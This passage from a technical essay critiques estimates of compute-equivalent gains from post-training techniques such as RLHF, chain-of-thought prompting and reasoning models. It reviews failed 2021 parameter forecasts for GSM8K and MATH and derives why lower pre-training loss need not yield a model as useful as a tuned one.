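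Even if the factors of 30 for SFT and 130 for RLHF are both right, multiplying them assumes that the factor of 30, which describes how GPT-3 behaved up to 175B parameters, also holds for much larger models. By the RLHF factor, the 1.3B InstructGPT would match an SFT model with about 170B parameters. That SFT model would then have to match a prompted base model 30 times larger, with about 5 trillion parameters, and nobody tested such a model. For the 175B InstructGPT, the same reasoning leads to a base model with about 680 trillion parameters.

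The total also depends on the starting point. The 3,900 is relative to GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, and Davidson and colleagues judged that prompt to be worth more than another 130-fold increase in compute. Multiplying the two would put the CEG over plain GPT-3 at more than 500,000. The prompt, which took an hour to write, would contribute as much to that total as RLHF.

Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains combine in this way. They suspect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, which would make the combined CEG much lower than the product, but they say they have too little data to test this. In the log-linear model, the factors multiply exactly if the points gained add up. In practice, the combined gain may be smaller than the sum because two techniques fix the same mistakes or because the score is approaching its ceiling.

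AlphaCode, a programming system, is one of the few systems in their survey with results for each step. Its developers added six techniques one at a time to a one-billion-parameter model, which together raised its solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of the six steps slightly lowered the score. A 300-million-parameter model with all six techniques scored 7.5%, just above the plain larger model, which had taken about six times the compute. The combined CEG is therefore at least 6. The formula gives about 8 when its slope is set from the two models that had all six techniques. If each technique had given a CEG of 5 and these had multiplied, the total would have been over 15,000.

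It is also unclear what model 3,900 times the compute would produce. Every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a 5-trillion-parameter version would have had 17 parameters per token, a very inefficient use of compute. The definition of CEG requires optimal training. By the 6ND rule, 3,900 times the compute of the 1.3B GPT-3 is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 280 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, more than twice as much. A base model with 3,900 times the compute of the smallest InstructGPT was therefore feasible by 2023, but one with 3,900 times as many parameters was not.

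The direct comparison in the original experiment supports only a factor of more than 135. The rest of the 3,900 comes from multiplication.

### What a shallow win-rate curve can tell us

Fitting a single line would avoid the multiplication, but win rates are poorly suited to it. In an invented example, a base model wins 20% of comparisons with a tuned model at 1.3B parameters and 25% at 175B. Size increases by a factor of 10^2.13, so each factor of ten adds about 2.35 points. On a straight line, the base model needs about 10.6 further factors of ten to gain the 25 points that would bring it to 50%, but other curves give very different answers.

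| Assumed curve above 175B | Further factors of ten | Size needed, as a multiple of 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through both points | 10.6 | about 44 billion |
| Logistic curve through both points | 8.1 | about 135 million |
| Straight line with twice the slope | 5.3 | about 210,000 |
| Curve that levels off at 40% | never | none |

The straight line and the logistic curve both pass through the two measured win rates, but the model sizes they imply differ more than 300-fold. Doubling the slope would mean a rise of 10 points between the two measured sizes, instead of the 5 in the example. The InstructGPT win rates had margins of error of 3 or 4 points each, so sampling noise alone could account for much of the difference between a 5-point and a 10-point rise.

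The "44 billion times" figure comes from the straight line. The measurements support only the weaker conclusion that the base model was improving slowly and was still far behind at 175B.

### What pushes the estimates up

A flat base curve inflates the CEG, as it did with InstructGPT's summarisation scores, because the gain from scaling is the denominator of the exponent. A technique that gains 5 points has a CEG of 10 if scaling by 100 gains 10 points, but a CEG of 10 billion if scaling by 100 gains only 1 point. A program that lets a model run code or store memories may allow it to do tasks that no plain model can do at any size, in which case no amount of extra pre-training compute would match the gain. Davidson and colleagues left several such programs without an estimate for this reason.

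Undertrained baselines make a scaling curve look flatter than it should. All three PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1.4 for the largest. The largest model therefore performed worse than it would have if its compute had been better split between parameters and tokens, and any technique compared with it looks more valuable than it is.

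Davidson and colleagues found signs of this when they checked their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt shows the model how to reason step by step. With PaLM, the CEG was about 9 on several tests and more than 67 on a letter puzzle. They then repeated the calculation with results from Anthropic models with 52B and 175B parameters, which were probably less undertrained than PaLM. The CEG fell between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Part of the drop is due to the choice of tests, since the Anthropic set involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

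On the eighth test, AQuA, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 175B model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would imply that the prompting had done great harm. This happened because the 175B model scored below the 52B model without chain-of-thought prompting, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the exponent was negative.

Comparisons between model families add another source of error. Orca, a 13B model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, which gave Orca a CEG of about 10. ChatGPT had also been instruction-tuned, so this comparison is weak evidence about base models.

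Researchers also choose what to publish. They may prefer tests on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger baseline when their own method beats it. A CEG can only be calculated from papers that include such a comparison.

A technique may help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. The factor by which the untuned model's compute must increase to match the tuned model then differs from the factor by which the tuned model's compute could be cut while still matching the untuned one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function of compute, f(C), defined so that a new training method with compute C/f(C) matches an old method with compute C.

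The paper's experiments concern pre-training, but they show how much the value can change with scale. Anson Ho discusses them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Ho calls an extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude heroic, and notes that the relationship between gain and scale may itself change with scale.

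Davidson and colleagues accept that individual estimates are noisy but argue that they are informative as a group. Most techniques had a CEG above 5 and many were above 20, so they conclude that cheap post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 10 or 100. They add that experiments could identify and exclude the most misleading cases, such as those where scaling does not help.

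This is a reasonable defence of the general finding, since errors in unrelated papers partly cancel out. But errors in the same direction do not, and flat curves, undertrained large models and selective publication all tend to raise the estimates. Using lower bounds has the opposite effect, so the net bias is hard to judge. Given these doubts, the estimate of "one or two factors of ten" for a typical technique is more reliable than 3,900 for InstructGPT or 1.2 million for Minerva, which are the extremes of the same collection.

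*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, uses the study more cautiously, citing it for the view that post-training is unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute scaling. It also suggests that regulators could add a safety margin, measured in equivalent pre-training compute, for techniques not yet invented. If a generation means a 100-fold increase in compute, as it roughly did between successive GPT models, a 3,900-fold gain would amount to almost two generations.

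### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The best-known later estimate concerns reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They collected benchmark scores and compute estimates for the GPT series and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the bottom and top of the scale. They then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's compute.

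On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the CEG was about 9. Across two maths tests and several other pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. OpenAI's reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

Using a sigmoid avoids predicting scores above 100%, but it makes the result very sensitive to small score differences near the top. On a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50% to 55%. Newer GPT models benefited from better algorithms and data as well as more compute. The fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it is probably too steep, and Ho and Berg warn that this could make the CEG too low.

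GPT-4o was already instruction-tuned, so the factor of 10 measures what reasoning training added to a tuned assistant and excludes the gap between a base model and that assistant. Multiplying it by InstructGPT's factor of 3,900 would repeat the earlier mistake with even less justification, because the two factors come from different models, tests and years.

The estimate also combines the effects of better training and longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the two effects for Anthropic's models. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and found that training and extra thinking contributed about equally. A CEG of 10 would then split into two factors of about 3. The split is imperfect because, even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times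 as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These kinds of compute do not exchange at a fixed rate. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of answering typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. A CEG for a reasoning model is therefore incomplete without a statement of how long the model could think.

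The benefit also varied by task, as it had in the earlier studies. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Those tasks are closer than competition maths to what InstructGPT's customers wanted. The CEG for tasks with so little improvement would be about 1. Ho and Berg also describe the compute implied by very large CEGs as "purely fictional", because there is not enough text to train a frontier model many orders of magnitude larger.

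*Scale or Reason?* (2025), which compares scaling with training small models on the worked solutions of stronger ones, uses a curve with an adjustable ceiling:

f(x) = α + β(1 − exp(−γx^δ))

Here x is compute, f(x) is accuracy, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. As compute grows, accuracy approaches α + β. A technique that lifts a model above that level has no finite CEG, just as the base model in the invented example never wins half of its comparisons if its curve levels off at 40%. A curve with a ceiling is more realistic than a line that rises forever, but it has four constants to fit, and locating the ceiling requires results close to it.

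Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the factor of 10 to interpret OpenAI's choices, without measuring it again. It argues that reasoning techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training matches an older recipe that needed $200 million of pre-training. A footnote calls the factor a rough estimate from limited data that depends on the benchmark.

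Better estimates have been slow to appear. Ho's 2026 essay summarises the 2023 study as finding gains of 5 to 30 times for individual techniques, without mentioning the figure of 3,900. He also lists the factor of 10 for reasoning models and an informal figure from Anthropic of 3 times a year, for which the company gave no reasoning. He says that developers publish too little about post-training compute to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the institute's work up to September 2026, includes no newer estimate of this kind.

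A gain from instruction tuning can be converted into extra pre-training compute on benchmarks where base and tuned models both improve steadily. For the tuned LLaMA models, interpolation gave a usable factor of 1.2 to 1.4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, classes RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable problems as important changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That goes too far for these benchmarks, but the objection is stronger for plain requests from users, where there may be no C′ because pre-training rewards something other than a helpful answer.

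Pre-training experiments show what a careful measurement would involve. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a change to how a transformer represents the positions of words. Its researchers trained compute-optimal models with and without the change at several scales, then measured how much more compute the standard design needed to reach the same loss. They warn that even with this method, drawing straight lines between widely spaced models overstates the saving. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the true curve lies below a straight line between two points and reaches a given loss with less compute. Davidson and colleagues often had only two or three sizes to work with.

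Davidson and colleagues had called for controlled experiments of this sort on post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest one so far, using chess, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and reinforcement learning to teach them to solve puzzles with known answers. They started reinforcement learning from many different points in pre-training to see which split of a fixed compute budget between the two stages gave the best result.

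They fitted a straight line to the observed range of the reinforcement learning results rather than a full sigmoid. Most of their runs ended before performance levelled off, and they judged that they could not reliably identify the ceiling from the early part of a curve. The line was steeper for models pre-trained on more games, so the value of reinforcement learning depended on how much pre-training came before it.

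The best split also changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's best share of compute rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew, so no single CEG could describe the gain. The benefit also depended on how many attempts at each puzzle the score allowed. With one attempt, reinforcement learning improved results at every size tested, but with 16 it did almost nothing for the larger models, and using the same compute for more pre-training often worked better.

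## Past extrapolations of maths scores and how they turned out

Two forecasts from 2021 show how log-linear extrapolation can fail. Both research teams drew a straight line through the maths scores of GPT-2 or GPT-3 models to estimate how many parameters a model would need to reach a target score. Other researchers have since passed both targets with far smaller models than predicted. Both teams used models fine-tuned on maths problems, so the forecasts are better evidence about extrapolation than about the gap between base and tuned models.

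### 10^16 parameters for school maths

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 training problems, gave the models a calculator, and scored one answer to each test problem. Assuming a log-linear trend, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the 175B GPT-3.

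The 6B model solved about 21%. A straight line from there to 80% at 10^16 parameters rises by about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for methods that improve faster with scale. The extrapolation also assumed that only size would change. A model with 10^16 parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would have had more than 33,000 parameters per token.

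### Choosing among many solutions

A model that writes a solution one token at a time cannot go back and correct a wrong step, so a single slip often ruins the answer. Cobbe and colleagues therefore had the model write many solutions and trained a second model, the verifier, to choose among them:

1. They fine-tuned a 6B GPT-3, the generator, for two passes over the training problems. With longer training, its solutions became too similar.
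2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.
3. They trained another 6B model, the verifier, on these labels. After each token, it estimated the probability that the solution was correct.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

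The 6B model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model that answered once, so adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, writing 100 solutions with one 6B model and checking them with another takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution of the same length with the 175B model, because computation is roughly proportional to a model's parameters times the tokens it processes. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rated highly.

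### 10^35 parameters for competition maths

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) made a more extreme forecast in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. MATH contains 12,500 high-school competition problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reports results for GPT-2 models trained on AMPS, a large collection of maths exercises, and then fine-tuned on MATH. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion. Assuming a log-linear trend, the paper estimates that reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters, which it calls impractical.

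The published scores are enough to reproduce this figure. A 15-fold increase in model size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per factor of ten. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take another 26 factors of ten. If the largest GPT-2 had scored half a point higher, by solving about 25 more of the 5,000 test problems, the estimate would have been about 10^28 parameters. The same table includes two GPT-3 models that were given worked examples in the prompt but not fine-tuned. They scored 3.0% at 13B parameters and 5.2% at 175B. A line through those two scores reaches 40% at about 10^29 parameters, a million times fewer than the published estimate.

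Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a 0.1B GPT-2 trained on AMPS did as well on MATH as a fine-tuned 13B GPT-3 without AMPS training. Better training text had matched a 130-fold increase in size. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms, not just larger models.

### How models passed the targets

Minerva passed the MATH target about a year later (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). Minerva is PaLM trained further on a mixture that was 95% maths web pages and scientific papers. The 62B model, which trained on 109 billion tokens of this mixture, solved 27.6% of MATH with one answer per problem and 43.4% with majority voting over 256 solutions. The forecast had required about 10^24 times as many parameters.

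Minerva's 540B version fell just short of the GSM8K target, solving 78.5% of the problems by voting over 40 solutions. By March 2023, that target had also been met. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists an earlier result of 87.3% for a version of the 70B Chinchilla that combined fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a model that ranked its solutions.

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) then passed 80% on GSM8K with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one to write solutions and one to verify them. They started from Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model that solved 44.6% of the problems by writing short Python programs. Fine-tuning raised this to 68.2%, and using the verifier to choose among 48 solutions per problem raised it to 81.5%. Running both models on 48 solutions takes less computation than generating one solution of the same length with a 175B model.

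These small models depended on a stronger one. GPT-3.5 wrote all 12.3 million problems and solutions in the fine-tuning set, about 1.8 billion tokens, using GSM8K's training questions as patterns. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $3,600, which excludes the cost of training GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 solved 77.4% of GSM8K with one attempt per problem, and the small models beat that score only with 48 attempts per problem and the verifier. The verifier was trained on human-written problems with known answers, so it added information that GPT-3.5 had not supplied.

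The result shows that a 1.3B model can have the skills GSM8K requires, but not that anyone could have produced it without a larger model. Copying of test questions seems a smaller concern. Only 22 of 11 million distinct synthetic questions shared a run of 13 words with the test set, though matching exact words misses paraphrases.

In 2024, a 7B model passed both targets with a single answer per problem. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on 960,000 synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K and, separately, on 480,000 modelled on MATH. GPT-4 Turbo wrote and checked the problems. The models solved 82.6% of GSM8K and 40.6% of MATH.

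| Year | Model | Added training | Answers per problem | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Minerva 62B | 109B tokens, mostly maths text | 100 (GSM8K) or 256 (MATH), majority vote | 68.5% | 43.4% |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 26B tokens, mostly maths text | 40 (GSM8K) or 64 (MATH), majority vote | 78.5% | 50.3% |
| By March 2023 | Chinchilla 70B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Several, ranked by a model | 87.3% | – |
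| 2023 | Phi-1.5, 1.3B + 1.3B verifier | 12.3M problems from GPT-3.5 | 48, ranked by the verifier | 81.5% | – |
| 2024 | LLaMA-2 7B | 960,000 or 480,000 problems from GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 82.6% | 40.6% |

### What made the difference

PaLM gives a rough test of whether the old lines would have held if developers had done nothing but build larger models. At 540 billion parameters, the MATH line predicts about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before its maths training. The GSM8K line predicts about 39%, and PaLM scored 56.5%. The comparison is loose because PaLM had examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The MATH forecast was still reasonable for a large model trained on ordinary text, but the GSM8K forecast was already too low.

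Even for MATH, the earlier slope did not hold. PaLM scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% at its three sizes, a rise of about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model would need about 3 × 10^19 parameters to reach 40%. That is still impractical, but more than fifteen orders of magnitude below the 2021 estimate.

The choice of pre-training text clearly mattered. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues trained copies of one 1.3B model for 150 billion tokens each on different maths collections, which kept size and token count constant. With examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

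| Maths text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile (mostly scientific papers) | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (papers, web pages and code) | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web pages) | 23.8% | 13.6% |

MathPile brought no real benefit, although the model trained on it for as long as the others trained on their collections. The collections also differ in size, from 9 to 120 billion tokens, so training repeated the smaller ones many times. This repetition explains only part of the gap, since the DeepSeekMath model was already ahead of the Proof-Pile-2 model after 50 billion tokens, about one full pass through Proof-Pile-2.

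LLaMA-2 7B shows how much general pre-training had improved by 2023. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on only the original GSM8K training problems, it scored 50.2%, compared with about 21% for the 6B GPT-3. By the 2021 extrapolation, a GPT-3 model would have needed more than 1,000 times as many parameters to score 50%. Meta had changed both the amount and the mix of text, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The fine-tuning settings also differed, but only GPT-3 had a calculator, which should have helped its score.

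The same experiment gave a very different result on MATH. After fine-tuning on the original 7,500 MATH problems, LLaMA-2 7B scored 8.4%, close to the 7.8% that the 2021 trend line predicts for a model of its size. Most of its later rise to 40.6% came from fine-tuning on 64 times as many problems, with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher.

Writing out the reasoning helped only the more capable models. Cobbe and colleagues found that the 6B GPT-3 scored 20.6% on GSM8K when trained to write out its steps, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. On MATH, the 1.5B GPT-2 scored 5.3% when it wrote out its steps and 6.9% when it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes caused errors in the rest of the solution. Their forecast was therefore based on models that gave only the final answer, whereas Minerva and its successors wrote out their steps.

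Three of the systems have scores at several stages, which roughly show how much each stage contributed. A dash marks a stage that the developers skipped or did not score separately.

| Stage | Minerva 540B on MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH | Phi-1.5 1.3B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pre-training | 8.8% | – | 44.6% |
| Further pre-training on maths text | 33.6% | 36.2% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 46.8% | 68.2% |
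| Reinforcement learning | – | 51.7% | – |
| Choosing among many answers | 50.3% | 60.9% | 81.5% |

Training on more maths text accounts for much of Minerva's and DeepSeekMath's final scores. Davidson and colleagues counted Minerva's extra training as fine-tuning when they calculated its compute-equivalent gain, but that training used the same objective as pre-training. If it counts as pre-training, Minerva is evidence for better pre-training rather than for instruction tuning.

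These contributions also depend on the order of the stages. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH problems significantly improved PaLM but not Minerva, which had apparently already learned from maths text what it could have learned from the problems.

### Base models pass the old targets

Base models have since passed both targets with a single answer per problem. The base version of GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K in 2023 with five worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI had included some of the GSM8K and MATH training problems in the model's pre-training text, so it described the score as between ordinary few-shot performance and full tuning for the benchmark. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, so this result cannot show how far off the parameter forecast was.

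The evidence for MATH is clearer because it comes from a small model. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, scored 54.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The larger 13B GPT-3 scored 5.6% in 2021, even after fine-tuning. Model size therefore cannot explain the improvement, which must come mostly from the training text and how the developers used it. The 2021 forecasts underestimated pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

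Tuning still raised Qwen's score a lot. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek R1 brought it to between 69.2% and 74.1%, depending on the number of solutions per problem. Reinforcement learning from the same base model brought it to 85.5%.

GSM8K and MATH are too easy to distinguish between the strongest models of 2026. Liu and colleagues measured 97.0% on GSM8K for a 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote Python, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that nearly 2% of its problems contain errors. On MATH, a 7B model had passed 85% by April 2025.

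### A forecast that held

While training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The team recorded the predictions before training ended. They used a power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for four of the other five were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

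The measure partly explains this success. If a model's pass rate on a problem rises from 1% to 2%, a test with one attempt will barely show the change, but the logarithm of the pass rate rises as much as it does from 40% to 80%. Many attempts per problem therefore show steady progress long before the model becomes reliable. This only works on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, which is why OpenAI left out the hardest ones. OpenAI also predicted a measure that few users would recognise, rather than GPT-4's score on the whole benchmark, which was 67.0%.

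OpenAI also controlled how it trained the large model and used similar methods for the small ones. Cobbe and Hendrycks were estimating how large future models would have to be to reach a given score, and other developers could change the data, the fine-tuning and the number of attempts. Predicting the score for a given budget is also easier than predicting the budget needed for a given score. On the MATH line, a tenfold change in parameters changes the predicted score by only 1.3 points, so an error of 1.3 points in the score makes the parameter estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

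A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of this kind on Pythia, a family of open models, by predicting the 12B model's pass rates from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models included some with at least about a hundredth of the 12B model's compute, and unreliable when all of them had less. OpenAI's prediction spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute. The GSM8K forecast extrapolated to a model 57,000 times the size of the largest one tested, and the MATH forecast to one about 10^26 times the size of the largest GPT-2.

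## Why lower pre-training loss need not mean a more useful model

The forecasts for GSM8K and MATH failed partly because test scores are hard to extrapolate. A larger base model's pre-training loss is much easier to forecast, but it measures how well the model predicts its corpus, which differs from how well it serves a user.

### The target of pre-training and the target of tuning

Let q(y|x) be the probability that a passage x in the training text continues with y, and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that continuation. The average loss then has two parts:

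loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the text and corresponds to the floor E. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over the text. It is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those of the text, so it corresponds to the reducible loss, which extra compute shrinks. A model whose loss reached E would reproduce the distribution of its corpus exactly, so it would leave questions unanswered as often as the corpus does.

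RLHF looks for a new distribution π that earns a high reward r without drifting far from the starting model p. For each prompt x, it maximises the average, over answers y drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/p(y|x))

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting and has nothing to do with the exponent β in the Chinchilla formula. Now define a distribution

π*(y|x) = p(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

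where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r = β·log(π*/p) + β·log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Real training only approximates this. The starting model p is usually the SFT model, which is already more likely to answer than the pre-trained model.

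As pre-training scales up, the model's distribution p approaches the text distribution q, and the tuned target approaches q·exp(r/β)/Z. The gap between q and that target depends on the text, the reward r and β, so adding parameters, tokens or compute does not change it.

Suppose an answer follows 10% of lone questions in the corpus, and the reward for an answer is 4.4β higher than for any other continuation. Tuning then multiplies the odds of an answer by e^4.4, or about 81.

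| Base model's chance of answering | Loss above the floor | Chance of answering after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.034 | 77% |
| 8% | 0.003 | 88% |
| 10% (perfect predictor) | 0 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.037 | 95% |

Scaling raises a base model's answer rate from 4% to a limit of 10%, while tuning the original model raises it to 77%. If judges prefer any answer to none and split ties evenly, the perfect predictor at that limit wins about 16% of comparisons with the tuned model. It would win only about 20% even if its answers were always better. The win rate levels off well below one half, so tuning has no finite compute-equivalent gain.

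A base model with lower loss can also be less useful than one with higher loss. For example, a model that answers 4% of the time predicts the corpus slightly better than one that answers 20% of the time.

### Prompts and training text that contain answers

This result assumes a plain request. A prompt c placed before the question changes the distribution by Bayes' rule:

q(y|x,c) ∝ q(y|x)·q(c|x,y)

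The second factor is how likely the prompt's text would be in a document where x continues with y. It has the same role as exp(r/β) in the tuned target. If a worked example is three times as likely in documents that answer their questions as in those that do not, four examples, treated as independent evidence, multiply the odds of an answer by 3^4, or 81. The perfect predictor would then answer 90% of the time without any tuning. Scale helps here because a better predictor estimates the effect of such cues more accurately.

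The two-targets argument therefore sets no general limit on how well a prompted base model can perform. But the prompt has to pick out documents whose answers resemble those the reward model favours, and the corpus may have few of them. A prompt that looks like an expert forum elicits the experts' digressions and mistakes along with their answers. Tuning has a limit too, since an answer with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after multiplication by exp(r/β). Ouyang and colleagues spent an hour on a prompt for GPT-3 that closed about half of its gap with InstructGPT, which suggests that prompts can achieve much of what tuning does, but not easily all of it.

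Changing the corpus changes what pre-training teaches the model to predict. In the same example, one in ten lone questions on the web comes with an answer. For every ten such questions, adding 80 dialogues in which an assistant answers a lone question raises the share answered to 81 in 90, or 90%. If one web page in 10,000 consists of a lone question, those dialogues make up less than 0.1% of the documents. A base model pre-trained on this mixture would answer plain requests nearly as reliably as the tuned model.

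The derivation still holds in that case, because the improvement comes from the added dialogues and not from scale. But adding them makes "pre-training alone" harder to define. A developer who adds assistant dialogues to the corpus, or to the mid-training that Lambert describes, is already teaching the model part of what SFT would teach it. A comparison between an old base model and a new one may therefore attribute to scale an improvement that came from the data.

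### From compute to loss

To estimate how useful a larger base model would be, a developer has to predict loss from compute, task scores from loss, and usefulness from task scores. The first of these relationships is the best established. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora. They fitted a scaling law to five small models and predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. That model took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. Training on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal raised the scaling law's coefficient but left its exponent about the same, so a single fit covered both this model, with 640 tokens per parameter, and a 6.9B model with 20.

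A 0.7% error in loss can correspond to a much larger error in compute. On the illustrative curve with a floor of 1.8 and b = 0.175, it equals about 25% more or less compute at a loss of 2.2, and more than a factor of two at a loss of 1.9.

The floor is the least certain part of the fit. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, mattered more than any other choice. When they tried 4 random settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 settings the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 the fit was accurate. Small models need this search because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

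The well-tuned laws predicted the loss of models several times larger. But when the team repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data and diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different floor. On the illustrative curve, where the floor is 1.8, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 1.9 takes about 2,800 times the compute. With the same exponent, it takes about 530 times the compute if the floor is 1.75, and about 67,000 times if the floor is 1.85.

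This uncertainty affected the team's own test case of whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after each block of computation. Placing them before gave lower loss at the sizes tested. The fitted curves predicted that placing them after would eventually give lower loss, at sizes nobody had trained, but only if each design had its own loss floor rather than a shared one. The team preferred placing them before, partly because that design was easier to tune and did better where they had data.

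### From loss to task scores

To predict task scores, Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve, from the loss L to the average error on a set of benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the share of questions that a model gets wrong, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The error is near ε for a very poor predictor and falls as the loss falls, reaching its minimum of ε − k·exp(−γE) when the loss reaches its floor, E. If a tuned model had a smaller error than that, again no base model on this curve could match it.

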